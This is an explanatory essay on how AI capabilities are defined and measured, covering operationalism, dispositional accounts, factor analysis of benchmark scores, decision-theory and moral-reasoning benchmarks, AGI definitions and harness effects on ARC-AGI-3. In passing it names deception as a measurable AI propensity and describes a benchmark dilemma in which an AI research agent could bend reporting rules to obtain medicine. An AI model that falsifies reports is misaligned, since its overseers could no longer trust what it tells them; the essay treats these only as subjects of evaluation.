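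Operationalists avoid the problem of non-existent attributes by defining each attribute by how it is measured. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept is the set of operations for measuring it, so length measured with a rod and length measured with light are strictly two concepts. The psychologist Edwin Boring had written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. On this view, a reasoning benchmark necessarily measures reasoning, because "reasoning" means whatever the benchmark measures.

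The drawback of defining a capability by its test is that no test can be wrong. If "coding ability" means the score on the tutorial-site benchmark, then a system that has memorized the site has coding ability. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of an animal's hunger. An experimenter can define it as hours since feeding, but a theorist interested in the body's need for food will object that this definition ignores how much energy the animal has used. An operationalist can only reply that the theorist has a different concept.

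Theory-relative results differ from operationalism, though they may look like a form of it, because the estimand comes from a theory rather than a procedure. Different sets of items can estimate the same ability. The theory can also fit the answers badly, which can't happen with a definition.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously*, revived Boring's phrase for a reason that realists can accept, including Borsboom, who requires attributes to exist. They start from the *mutualism model*, in which abilities such as memory and language skill strengthen each other as a person develops, so scores on different tests correlate even though no general ability causes them all. If this model is right, general intelligence is an index, like a stock market index, which summarizes share prices but doesn't cause them. Because there is no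 hidden quantity to check an index against, people have to choose between indexes on practical grounds, mainly by how well they predict. An index could even include the number of books a person owns.

An average over many benchmarks may be an index of this kind, and realists needn't dispute an evaluator who presents it as one. But if it is such an index, it can't explain why a system solved a problem, just as a rise in a stock market index doesn't explain why one company's shares went up.

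### Capabilities as dispositions

Realists also need to explain what sort of thing a capability could be. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, think that it is a *disposition*, a property that consists in what something would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. In the same way, a system's capability is a relationship between the demands of a task and the probability of success, which they write as

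p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour (such as giving a correct answer), π the features of the task and its setting, and θ the properties of the system. The paper distinguishes capabilities from *propensities*, such as a tendency to deceive, which vary with incentives rather than difficulty.

To measure a capability, evaluators need a hypothesis about which features of a task affect success, and a way to measure those features that doesn't depend on how systems perform. They don't have to understand a model's inner workings, just as we can measure how fragile glass is by varying the force and seeing when it breaks, without knowing how cracks spread through it.

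Voudouris and colleagues use a cup of tea to illustrate what goes wrong otherwise. In their example, we want to measure the tea's temperature but know nothing about thermal expansion. We collect eight crude indicators: some glass tubes of unknown liquids with a single mark on each, a piece of chocolate, your hand and my hand. When we dip them all in the tea, five respond, because the liquid passes the mark, the chocolate melts or somebody flinches, so we report a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher number. But the number depends on which indicators we happened to have, and we couldn't use it for anything hotter or colder than they can register.

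The problem is that we have no independent knowledge of the thresholds, not that we are counting responses. If we knew that the eight indicators responded at 30, 35, 40 and so on up to 65 degrees, five responses would put the tea between 50 and 55 degrees.

An evaluator who fits an item response model in effect estimates each item's difficulty from how many other systems pass it. Voudouris and colleagues object that "difficulty" then means only that many systems failed the item. Adding stronger systems or removing weaker ones changes the estimates, yet a system's capability can't depend on which other systems took the test.

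Some of these shifts are harmless because they move only the zero of the scale and don't change the differences between systems. Evaluators can test for the harmful kind. Suppose a weak system gets one item right 73% of the time and another 50% of the time, which puts the items one unit apart in difficulty under the Rasch model. A stronger system that gets the first item right 88% of the time should then get the second right 73% of the time. If it gets the second right 85% of the time, the gap in difficulty depends on which system takes the test, and the model is wrong about these items. Voudouris and colleagues criticize only item response models based on performance data alone. They don't object when psychologists use a theory of memory to predict which items will be hard.

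Their own method has four steps:

- Define the system under test. A model with a safety filter is a different system from the model alone, much as a glass in a protective box is different from the glass.
- Propose which features of the task or its setting affect the behaviour.
- Measure those features for every task before testing any system.
- Vary the features and estimate how the probability of success changes.

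For arithmetic, they suggest the number of steps in a problem, the number of digits and how much carrying it involves. They don't report any results, but some invented ones show what the method could add to an average:

| Steps in the problem | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 100% | 95% | 15% | 0% | 62% |
| System B | 75% | 70% | 62% | 55% | 48% | 62% |

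A benchmark with equal numbers of each kind of problem would give the two systems the same score. The fuller results show that system A is reliable up to four steps and nearly useless beyond that, while system B makes mistakes at every length but gets worse slowly. Voudouris and colleagues also hope to predict success on tasks harder than any that evaluators can test. The table gives some reason for caution about this, since someone who had seen only system A's first three results would probably not have expected it to score 15% at eight steps.

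Nobody yet knows which features make problems hard for language models, and Voudouris and colleagues expect the first hypotheses to be incomplete or wrong. They think evaluators can still make progress if they state their assumptions, as early thermometer makers did despite a mistaken theory of heat. (They call this theory phlogiston, but presumably mean caloric.) So they object much more to scores based on no theory of the task than to the use of several theories.

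Two evaluators who choose different features may both be right. One glass can be more fragile than another when something hits it and less fragile when somebody pours in boiling water. Similarly, one system can be better with long numbers and another with many steps. The evaluators disagree about a fact only if they make conflicting claims, for example if one says that the number of digits makes no difference once the number of steps is fixed and the other says it does. They can settle that by testing.

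### One intelligence or many

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disputes about AI to unstated views of intelligence. *Intelligence realists* believe that a single process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. *Intelligence pluralists* believe that there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that ranking different kinds of system by intelligence is impossible or meaningless.

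Intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism are easy to confuse with measurement realism and measurement pluralism. As Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge, their intelligence realism combines the claim that intelligence is real with the claim that it is one thing. A measurement realist needs only the first claim, and could believe in seven real and separate abilities. Intelligence pluralism is also a view about how many capacities there are, so someone who holds it may still insist that each capacity has one right theory.

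The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter take the realist approach when they define an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance in different environments. The choice of weights can decide which agent counts as more intelligent. If there are only two environments, and agent A scores 0.9 and 0.3 in them while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.7, then weights of 0.8 and 0.2 put A ahead by 0.78 to 0.46. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 put B ahead by 0.61 to 0.48. A realist therefore has to give a principled reason for choosing one set of weights, and a pluralist doubts that such a reason exists.

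Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. In a forest, landmarks would be a better guide. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, by different means. A pluralist would say that this problem exists only in the analyst's description. The two could agree about every path an ant takes, so watching more ants probably wouldn't settle the disagreement.

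Many researchers hold mixed positions. Some believe in one universal process but use a separate test for each domain, because nobody knows how to measure that process. Others believe in many kinds of intelligence but still try to break each one down into simple algorithms. Benchmarks that report both domain scores and an overall ranking also take a mixed position.

Oldenburg and colleagues claim that the two camps read the same evidence in opposite ways, but one of their examples is weak. They contrast a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who saw early signs of general intelligence in the language model GPT-4, with a 2021 article by Melanie Mitchell, who doubted that narrow successes are steps towards general intelligence. Her article came first, so she wasn't interpreting the same results.

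Their example of sudden improvements is better. Some researchers thought larger models had abruptly acquired abilities such as arithmetic, and others replied that all-or-nothing scoring made gradual progress look abrupt. Suppose a model earns a mark only if it gets all five digits of an answer right, and its errors on different digits are independent. As its success on single digits rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Researchers can check this explanation by scoring the digits separately. A pluralist may still doubt that the model "does arithmetic" in the sense a person does, and rescoring the answers won't resolve that doubt.

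### What the results can rule out

Evaluators can test a theory of a capability by how well it fits existing results, how well it predicts results on new tasks, and how well its estimates generalize across different groups of systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied the first two tests to 4,395 openly available language models. Kearns analyzed the models' scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard using factor analysis, which explains a large set of scores by a few hidden factors plus error. A statistical check suggested five factors.

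Kearns suspected that earlier studies had mistaken a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, for a general ability, so some versions of the analysis let size influence the factors directly. In some versions, scores also rose with the factors along an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line.

All four combinations fitted the scores acceptably by psychologists' usual standards. With a straight line and without size, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared, and it was moderately related to size. With the curve and with size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size. But the version with the curve and *without* size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the general factor. A relationship with size also wouldn't make the factor an illusion, just as children's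 height is real even though it increases with age.

The measures of fit also gave conflicting results. The version with the curve but without size reproduced the correlations between subtasks more closely than the version with both, which did better on criteria that penalize a model for estimating more quantities.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't end the uncertainty, because different sets of factors can fit the same data equally well, a problem Thurstone faced. Suppose that tests X and Y depend on two uncorrelated factors, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for X, and 0.6 and −0.4 for Y. Multiplying the weights for each factor and adding the results gives the correlation between the tests, 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The first factor looks like a general ability that helps equally with both tests and accounts for 69% of the variation due to the factors. But weights of 0.71 and 0.14 for X, and 0.14 and 0.71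 for Y, also give a correlation of 0.20. With these weights, the factors look like two narrow abilities, each accounting for half of that variation. No amount of data from these two tests could favour one description over the other, so a percentage like Kearns's 72% partly reflects which description the software selects.

Prediction is a harder test. Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the results of the weakest 80% of models on the missing subtask to predict those of the strongest 20%. The mean squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.156 for Kearns's model with size and the curve, 1.473 for a rival that summarizes the scores without allowing for measurement error, and 3.561 for predictions from size alone.

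Both sets of capability estimates beat size on all 19 subtasks, so they evidently contain more than size. The choice between them is much less clear. Kearns's model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but about 70% of its total advantage came from one subtask, on working out when somebody could have done something. The difference was not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.637. (Kearns seems to have treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Pairing them by subtask lowers the p-value to about 0.18, which is still not significant.)

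Predictions based on task demands could be more informative, because the evaluator fixes the demands in advance. Voudouris and colleagues cite ADeLe, a 2025 project by Lexin Zhou and colleagues that rates the demands of questions and uses the ratings to predict whether a system will answer new ones correctly. Good predictions would show that the ratings capture something about why questions are hard, but not that each demand has the right name. A rating for "reasoning" might predict well because questions that need more reasoning are also longer. The better predictor may also be harder to interpret, as Arda and colleagues found when they compared unnamed abilities with named skills.

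Stability across groups is the least developed of these tests. Kearns describes a study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors in the results of 29 language models. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and settled on two factors, one of them a general ability. These studies used different tasks, so their results don't strictly conflict with Kearns's five factors, but they give little reason to believe in any particular number. Ilić and Gignac's most useful result may be that they couldn't get an acceptable fit when they first tried to sort the tasks by abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence.

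### Changing the system

AI evaluators have an advantage over psychologists here, because they can make two copies of a model and train only one on algebra. If tests correlate only because they all depend on one general ability, and the training raises that ability, then scores on a test that correlates 0.9 with it should improve one and a half times as much as scores on a test that correlates 0.6. If tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of skills, as Godfrey Thomson proposed, scores should improve more on tests that share more skills with algebra. They shouldn't improve at all on a test that shares none, however strongly it correlates with the others. Scores from models without this extra training may fit both theories equally well, but this experiment could distinguish them.

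Kearns acknowledges that the thesis can't support causal claims, and suggests intervening on the parts of a model that seem responsible for a capability. The results of such experiments would still need interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Researchers who change their theory to fit the failure should collect fresh data before they publish the new version, because it may fit only the peculiarities of one sample. AI evaluators could get fresh data by writing new items or by setting some aside at the start.

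Experiments can therefore eliminate some theories about what causes a system's successes and failures, and there may well be a right one. They help less with the conceptual theory. Suppose evaluators establish beyond doubt that long sentences make a system fail at mathematical word problems. Every theory of the system has to be consistent with that result. But one evaluator can count reading long sentences as part of mathematical reasoning, while another treats it as a nuisance that hides the system's real ability. They can't tell from failure rates who is right, though they may be able to agree once they know whether the system will be used to read contracts or solve equations.

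## How are capabilities tested when experts disagree about what counts as success?

People who disagree about what mathematical reasoning is can still agree on the answers to math problems, but in some fields experts disagree about the answers too. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what a rational person should do in certain puzzles, and for far longer about what a good person should do. Evaluators still test language models on both kinds of question. They also test general intelligence, though experts disagree about which tasks such a test should include.

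### One box or two

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick brought to wide attention in 1969, you face two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is almost always right has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the closed box only if they guessed you would take only that box.

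*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and would still do so if the predictor were right only 51% of the time. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the act that will cause the best outcome. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and your choice can't change that. Either way, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, so CDT recommends taking both.

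Supporters of evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both know the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes many decision theorists for holding strong opinions about which theory is best for the problem without specifying an objective measure of performance. Specifying one would make the argument clearer but might not end it, because choosing a measure more or less means choosing a side. EDT does better if we compare the average winnings of people who follow each theory, while CDT does better if we compare what you got with what you would have got from the same two boxes by choosing differently.

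### Knowing a theory and favouring one

In December 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and his colleagues described a set of Newcomb-like questions now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, while the other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box.

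*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes part of a capability question in which Alice is about to play a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and must decide whether to buy and wear a sleep mask. The question has a definite answer once we know how Alice makes decisions, and people who disagree about which decision theory is right can agree on that answer. If she follows EDT and can see what the boxes contain, she will take both, because that is plainly worth $1,000 more. The predictor foresees this and leaves the big box empty. If she wears the mask, she is back in the original problem, so she takes one box and probably gets the million. She should therefore buy the mask. If she follows CDT, she will take both boxes with or without the mask, so buying it would waste money.

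An attitude question doesn't name a theory. In one example, two exact copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. EDT favours cooperating, since a copy will almost certainly make the same choice, while CDT favours defecting, since one copy's choice has no effect on the other's.

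Epoch AI reports accuracy on the capability questions only, where random guessing scores 40%. A second expert independently checked every answer, and the benchmark's designers believe a model could score at or close to 100%. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) does the same in its Conceptual Reasoning Index, where the capability questions count for 20% of the total and the attitude questions are not counted. A high score shows that a model is good at working out what follows from a decision theory in these odd situations. It doesn't show that the model decides well, because experts disagree about which decisions are right.

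The attitude questions are harder to interpret. One asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks, given a gene that causes both. "No" seems correct under any theory, so it is odd that this is classed as an attitude question. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses another, in which an assistant notices that a user's program will make an AI agent behave more as CDT recommends, and has to say whether it must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" four times out of four. This counts as the CDT answer, but "no" could also reflect a judgment that "must" is too strong.

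*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026) recounts that Oesterheld's team found that, among the models of 2024, those with higher capability scores were more likely to take one box. The same was true of models that did well on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. The seven newer models tested in the 2026 post all took one box.

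The "smoking" in the post's title refers to a problem in which a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. On the simplest reading, you shouldn't smoke under EDT, because smoking is evidence that you have the gene, while under CDT you have no reason to abstain. A model that takes one box and also smokes fits neither theory. It fits *functional decision theory* (FDT), under which you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of you. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*. But an evaluator who counts one-box answers as support for EDT would record these models as favouring a theory they don't pick when asked.

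If more capable models one-box, that doesn't establish that one-boxing is right. They may have learned to do it from the same text they learned decision theory from, or in later training. For example, the Kimi post reports that extra training by reward made one model, Kimi K2.6, 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory (CDT) the correct theory, which isn't evidence for CDT.

### Moral reasoning without an answer key

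The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, handled moral disagreement by focusing on values that people share. This gives evaluators an answer key, but they learn little from it about the dilemmas that divide thoughtful people. *MoReBench* (2025) describes ETHICS as an early step, and objects that ETHICS and most later tests assess what a system decides instead of how it reasons.

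MoReBench evaluates moral reasoning by its procedure, meaning whether a response notices the considerations that matter, weighs them against each other, explains the result clearly and gives useful advice that does no harm. This avoids specifying the right conclusion to each dilemma, which would be necessary under the rival theory that good moral judgement means reaching the right conclusion. Responses are scored against 23,018 criteria, which 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

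Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Suppose a dilemma had three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −3, and a response met the first and third. It would earn 3 points for meeting the first, but miss the 2 points for meeting the second and the 3 points for avoiding the third, so it would score 3 out of 8, or 37.5 on a scale of 100. (Read literally, the paper's equation would count meeting the third criterion in the response's favour, but the text makes the intention clear.) A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. The researchers chose one that was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 but cost $1.91 instead of $156 in their trial.

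To check that the criteria don't favour one side, two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 dilemmas. The groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. Similar scores are what a test should produce for somebody who wants help thinking a problem through, but somebody who believes one of the conclusions is wrong may not accept a test that gives a good argument for it equal marks. The experts also scored well below the maximum of 1, so a model with a similar score may be missing things that a philosopher would also leave out of a good 500-word argument.

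Long responses tend to meet more criteria, so the researchers also report a corrected score, which is the original score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average response length in characters. A model that scores 60 with responses of 2,000 characters drops to 30, while one that scores 45 with 1,000 characters stays at 45. The smallest model did best in three of the five model families they compared before the correction, and the largest did best in four after it. Even people who fully agree that moral reasoning is a procedure would still have to decide whether being brief is part of doing it well.

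On average, the models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for integrating different considerations logically. These averages come from the paper's table; its text gives lower ones. The paper reports almost no correlation between MoReBench scores and scores on mathematics, coding or general reasoning, and concludes that those benchmarks can't predict moral reasoning. With only 14 models, though, a correlation would have to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

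### Reasoning like a Kantian

A companion set, MoReBench-Theory, comes closer to DTBench's capability questions. It has 150 dilemmas and tells the model which of five ethical frameworks to use:

- Kantian deontology: follow rules that everyone could follow, and never treat people merely as a means
- Benthamite act utilitarianism: choose the act that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain
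- Aristotelian virtue ethics: do what a person of good character would do
- Scanlonian contractualism: follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject
- Gauthierian contractarianism: follow rules that self-interested people would agree on by bargaining

Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian reasoning and 64.8% on utilitarian reasoning, compared with 58.0% on virtue ethics and 56.7% on contractarianism. Individual models varied much more. On virtue ethics, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%.

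MoReBench calls the difference between the averages "partiality" towards the Kantian and utilitarian frameworks. This is misleading, because the models were told which framework to use. At most, the averages show which frameworks the models apply best, and they may not show even that, since each framework seems to have had its own 30 dilemmas and criteria. The virtue ethics dilemmas could have been harder, or the experts who wrote their criteria could have been stricter.

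To find out what models favour, evaluators have to let them choose. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) collected 29,134 choices from ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and turned the choices between single acts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Acts connected with authority had the highest average rating in eight models, and acts connected with loyalty had the highest in the other two. Acts connected with sanctity had the lowest in all ten. The gap between authority and sanctity averaged 47 points across the models. On the usual Elo scale, models would choose an authority act over a sanctity act about 57% of the time, so the preference is consistent but weak.

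Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluators should describe a model's values and not prescribe what they ought to be. Johnson's benchmark compares the spread of a model's answers with how people in different countries answered the World Values Survey. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam, and furthest from those from the Netherlands. This comparison shows whose opinions the model's answers resemble, but a hospital could not use it to determine whether the model gives good advice about end-of-life care.

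Skill in applying a theory doesn't meet the hospital's need either. A philosopher who rejects utilitarianism may explain its implications better than most utilitarians can, and many people with excellent moral judgement have never studied moral theory. A model could get full marks under all five frameworks and still give poor advice when they conflict. For example, if a lie would spare a dying patient pointless distress, a utilitarian may recommend it and a Kantian will forbid it. A doctor who knows both verdicts still has to decide which to follow. Good judgement also includes noticing moral problems that nobody has pointed out, which MoReBench doesn't test because every prompt presents the model with a dilemma.

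The gap between the skill and the capability is smaller for readers who accept one of the theories. A utilitarian can treat the utilitarian score as evidence about moral judgement itself, and a follower of EDT can treat a score on what EDT recommends in much the same way. Other readers can accept the same scores only as evidence that the model understands a view they think is mistaken.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

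Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten equally weighted domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

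François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the ARC-AGI tests, has a different theory, that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, a system that solves a problem because it already knows how hasn't shown much intelligence. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn everything that people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people normally need.

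We can't compare the two definitions directly from these scores, because Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, while ARC Prize's page gives results for a later model, GPT-6 Astra. But we can work out how much a single system's results could differ under the two definitions. Of the ten domains, on-the-spot reasoning is the closest to ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5 already had 7 of its 10 points. If GPT-5 became perfect at learning new games and nothing else changed, its total would rise only from 57% to 60%. And a system with superb knowledge, mathematics, perception and memory could score around 90% on the ten domains while being hopeless at any game it hadn't seen before.

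People who agree on the human model of abilities can still disagree about how to score it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. GPT-5 averages 57%, the same as an imaginary system that scores 57% in every domain. Under the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), the imaginary system would still get 57%, but GPT-5 would get zero because it scores zero for memory storage. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that can't retain new information between sessions can be generally intelligent, and criticises the equal weights. GPT-5's total would fall to 44% if memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, and rise to 63% if memory storage were excluded.

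*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor abilities, so a system that was perfect at every cognitive task but lacked these abilities would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its limbs and sensors. Neither choice follows from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. For most purposes, the ten separate scores are more useful than the total because readers can reweight them or ignore irrelevant domains.

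Chollet's theory is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify a unit for measuring efficiency. ARC Prize counts actions. GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the median successful human on 96% of levels, so by this measure it learns more efficiently than people do. It is less efficient than people when measured by cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, and people cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. If we count only the electricity that would power a person's brain, ARC Prize puts the human cost at less than a tenth of a cent per game.

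### Which GPT-6 Astra?

Astra also has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tested it in September 2026 with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI, Astra's developer, designed for it. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. Astra's best score with this harness was 99.9%.

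| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points. TNW also admits that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing conversations on GPT-5.6 Sol.

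So a theory of a capability also has to specify which system has it. Voudouris and colleagues make this the first step of their method, and would treat Astra with each harness as a separate system. ARC Prize considers both scores legitimate measures of different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

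The adapter may still be the fairer choice for comparing Astra with people. Human players had no notepad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking, whereas a model in the Standard harness loses its thoughts unless it writes them down. Astra was using the adapter when it beat the human median on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a member of ARC Prize as saying that Astra effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. That is a reasonable description of Astra with the adapter, but a customer who runs the model in other software may have a weaker system.

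ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, even with a score of 99.9%. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, while ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire. A near-perfect score shows that the system is very good at learning small, predictable games. How well this ability carries over to learning a trade or running a laboratory is a separate question, and we can't answer it from the definition.

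### Would two experts write the same answer key?

Naming a theory works best when the theory gives definite answers. A simple way to test this is to have two experts apply the theory separately and see whether they agree. DTBench comes close to this because a second expert independently checked each answer. A result such as "the model gets 90% of these questions right" then depends very little on who wrote the answer key.

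In MoReBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each list of criteria. This probably improved the lists, but it doesn't show whether two Kantians starting from scratch would have written similar ones. The experts agreed well (0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on whether a response met criteria that had already been written. They could agree much less on which considerations belong in the list and how much each should count. If so, "assuming Kantian deontology" doesn't fully state the theory behind the score, and the evaluator should publish the criteria and weights as part of that theory. The same goes for the weights in a definition of AGI and the unit of efficiency in ARC-AGI-3.

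Even a theory with a precise rule can leave a lot to judgement. Under act utilitarianism, the AI agent with the scarce medicine should do whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Two utilitarians can fully accept this rule and still put opposite answers in the answer key, because one expects the false report to save the children and the other expects an auditor to find it and shut the programme down.

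## What follows when theories of a capability disagree about the result?

Two utilitarians who fill in an answer key differently will give the same language model different scores. Sometimes these don't need to be reconciled, because an engineer and a cognitive scientist can each use the score that suits their purpose. But people often want a single conclusion and don't know which theory to believe. They can keep only what all the theories support, report a range, weight the theories by how likely each is to be right, or give each theory one vote. These methods can lead to different conclusions from the same results.

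### Keeping what every theory supports

Suppose that three theories of reasoning rank systems A, B and C as follows:

| Theory | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |

A ranks above C under every theory, but the order within the other two pairs depends on the theory. An evaluator who reports only the rankings shared by all the theories will say that A reasons better than C and leave B unranked. "A above C" is a *robust result*, meaning one that holds under every theory in a stated set.

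A ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared is a *partial ordering*. The economist Amartya Sen used partial orderings in the 1970s to study inequality. Measures of income inequality often rank countries differently, and he suggested relying on the comparisons on which the measures agree. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, gives an example from science. One theory has at least as much scope as another if it implies everything the other implies. If each of two theories implies something the other doesn't, we can't say which has more scope.

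Leaving a pair uncompared is different from recording a tie. Suppose every theory ranks A above C, but the theories disagree about how B compares with each. If the evaluator recorded B as tied with both, readers would wrongly conclude that A and C were tied too.

This method fails when the set contains too many theories or poorly chosen ones. Adding a theory can remove a comparison but never restore one, so a single bad theory can eliminate a result that all the sensible ones support. A developer whose system came last could eliminate that result by proposing a theory under which the system comes first, such as the definition of safety that rewards refusing every request. The evaluator therefore has to justify each theory in the set, preferably before seeing the results.

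### Shared errors

The population biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 for trusting robust results. Biologists' models of populations all contain false simplifications. If several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Bycroft's 2010 *Going Outside the Model*). The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurement and perception. We trust that a table is there partly because we can both see and touch it, and sight and touch go wrong for different reasons. Claude Pouillet's different kinds of thermometer supported each other in this way at the freezing point of mercury.

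Agreement means much less when the methods share a source of error. Orzack and Sober raised this objection to Levins in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). If we know that at least one of the models is true, then anything they all imply is true. But biologists usually know that every model is false in some respect, so the models may agree only because of a shared assumption. Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that robustness analysis separates conclusions that depend on the models' common core from those that depend on their simplifications. Plutynski also defends Levins in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (2004), calling robustness analysis a tool for something close to confirmation.

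The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A robust result shows that a conclusion follows from what the models share, but someone still has to test what they share. Suppose AI system A correctly answers every item that system B does, plus ten more. The plain average, the Rasch model and the two-parameter model (if every item's discrimination is positive) must all rank A first, because each counts an extra right answer in a system's favour. If A got those ten right because the questions had leaked, all three will be wrong. Similarly, averages and item response theory mostly gave the same rankings in Jo and Wilson's experiment, but both relied on the same answer keys, so their agreement couldn't have exposed a mistake in a key. Newly written questions or a trial on real work would be a better check, because they are likely to go wrong for different reasons.

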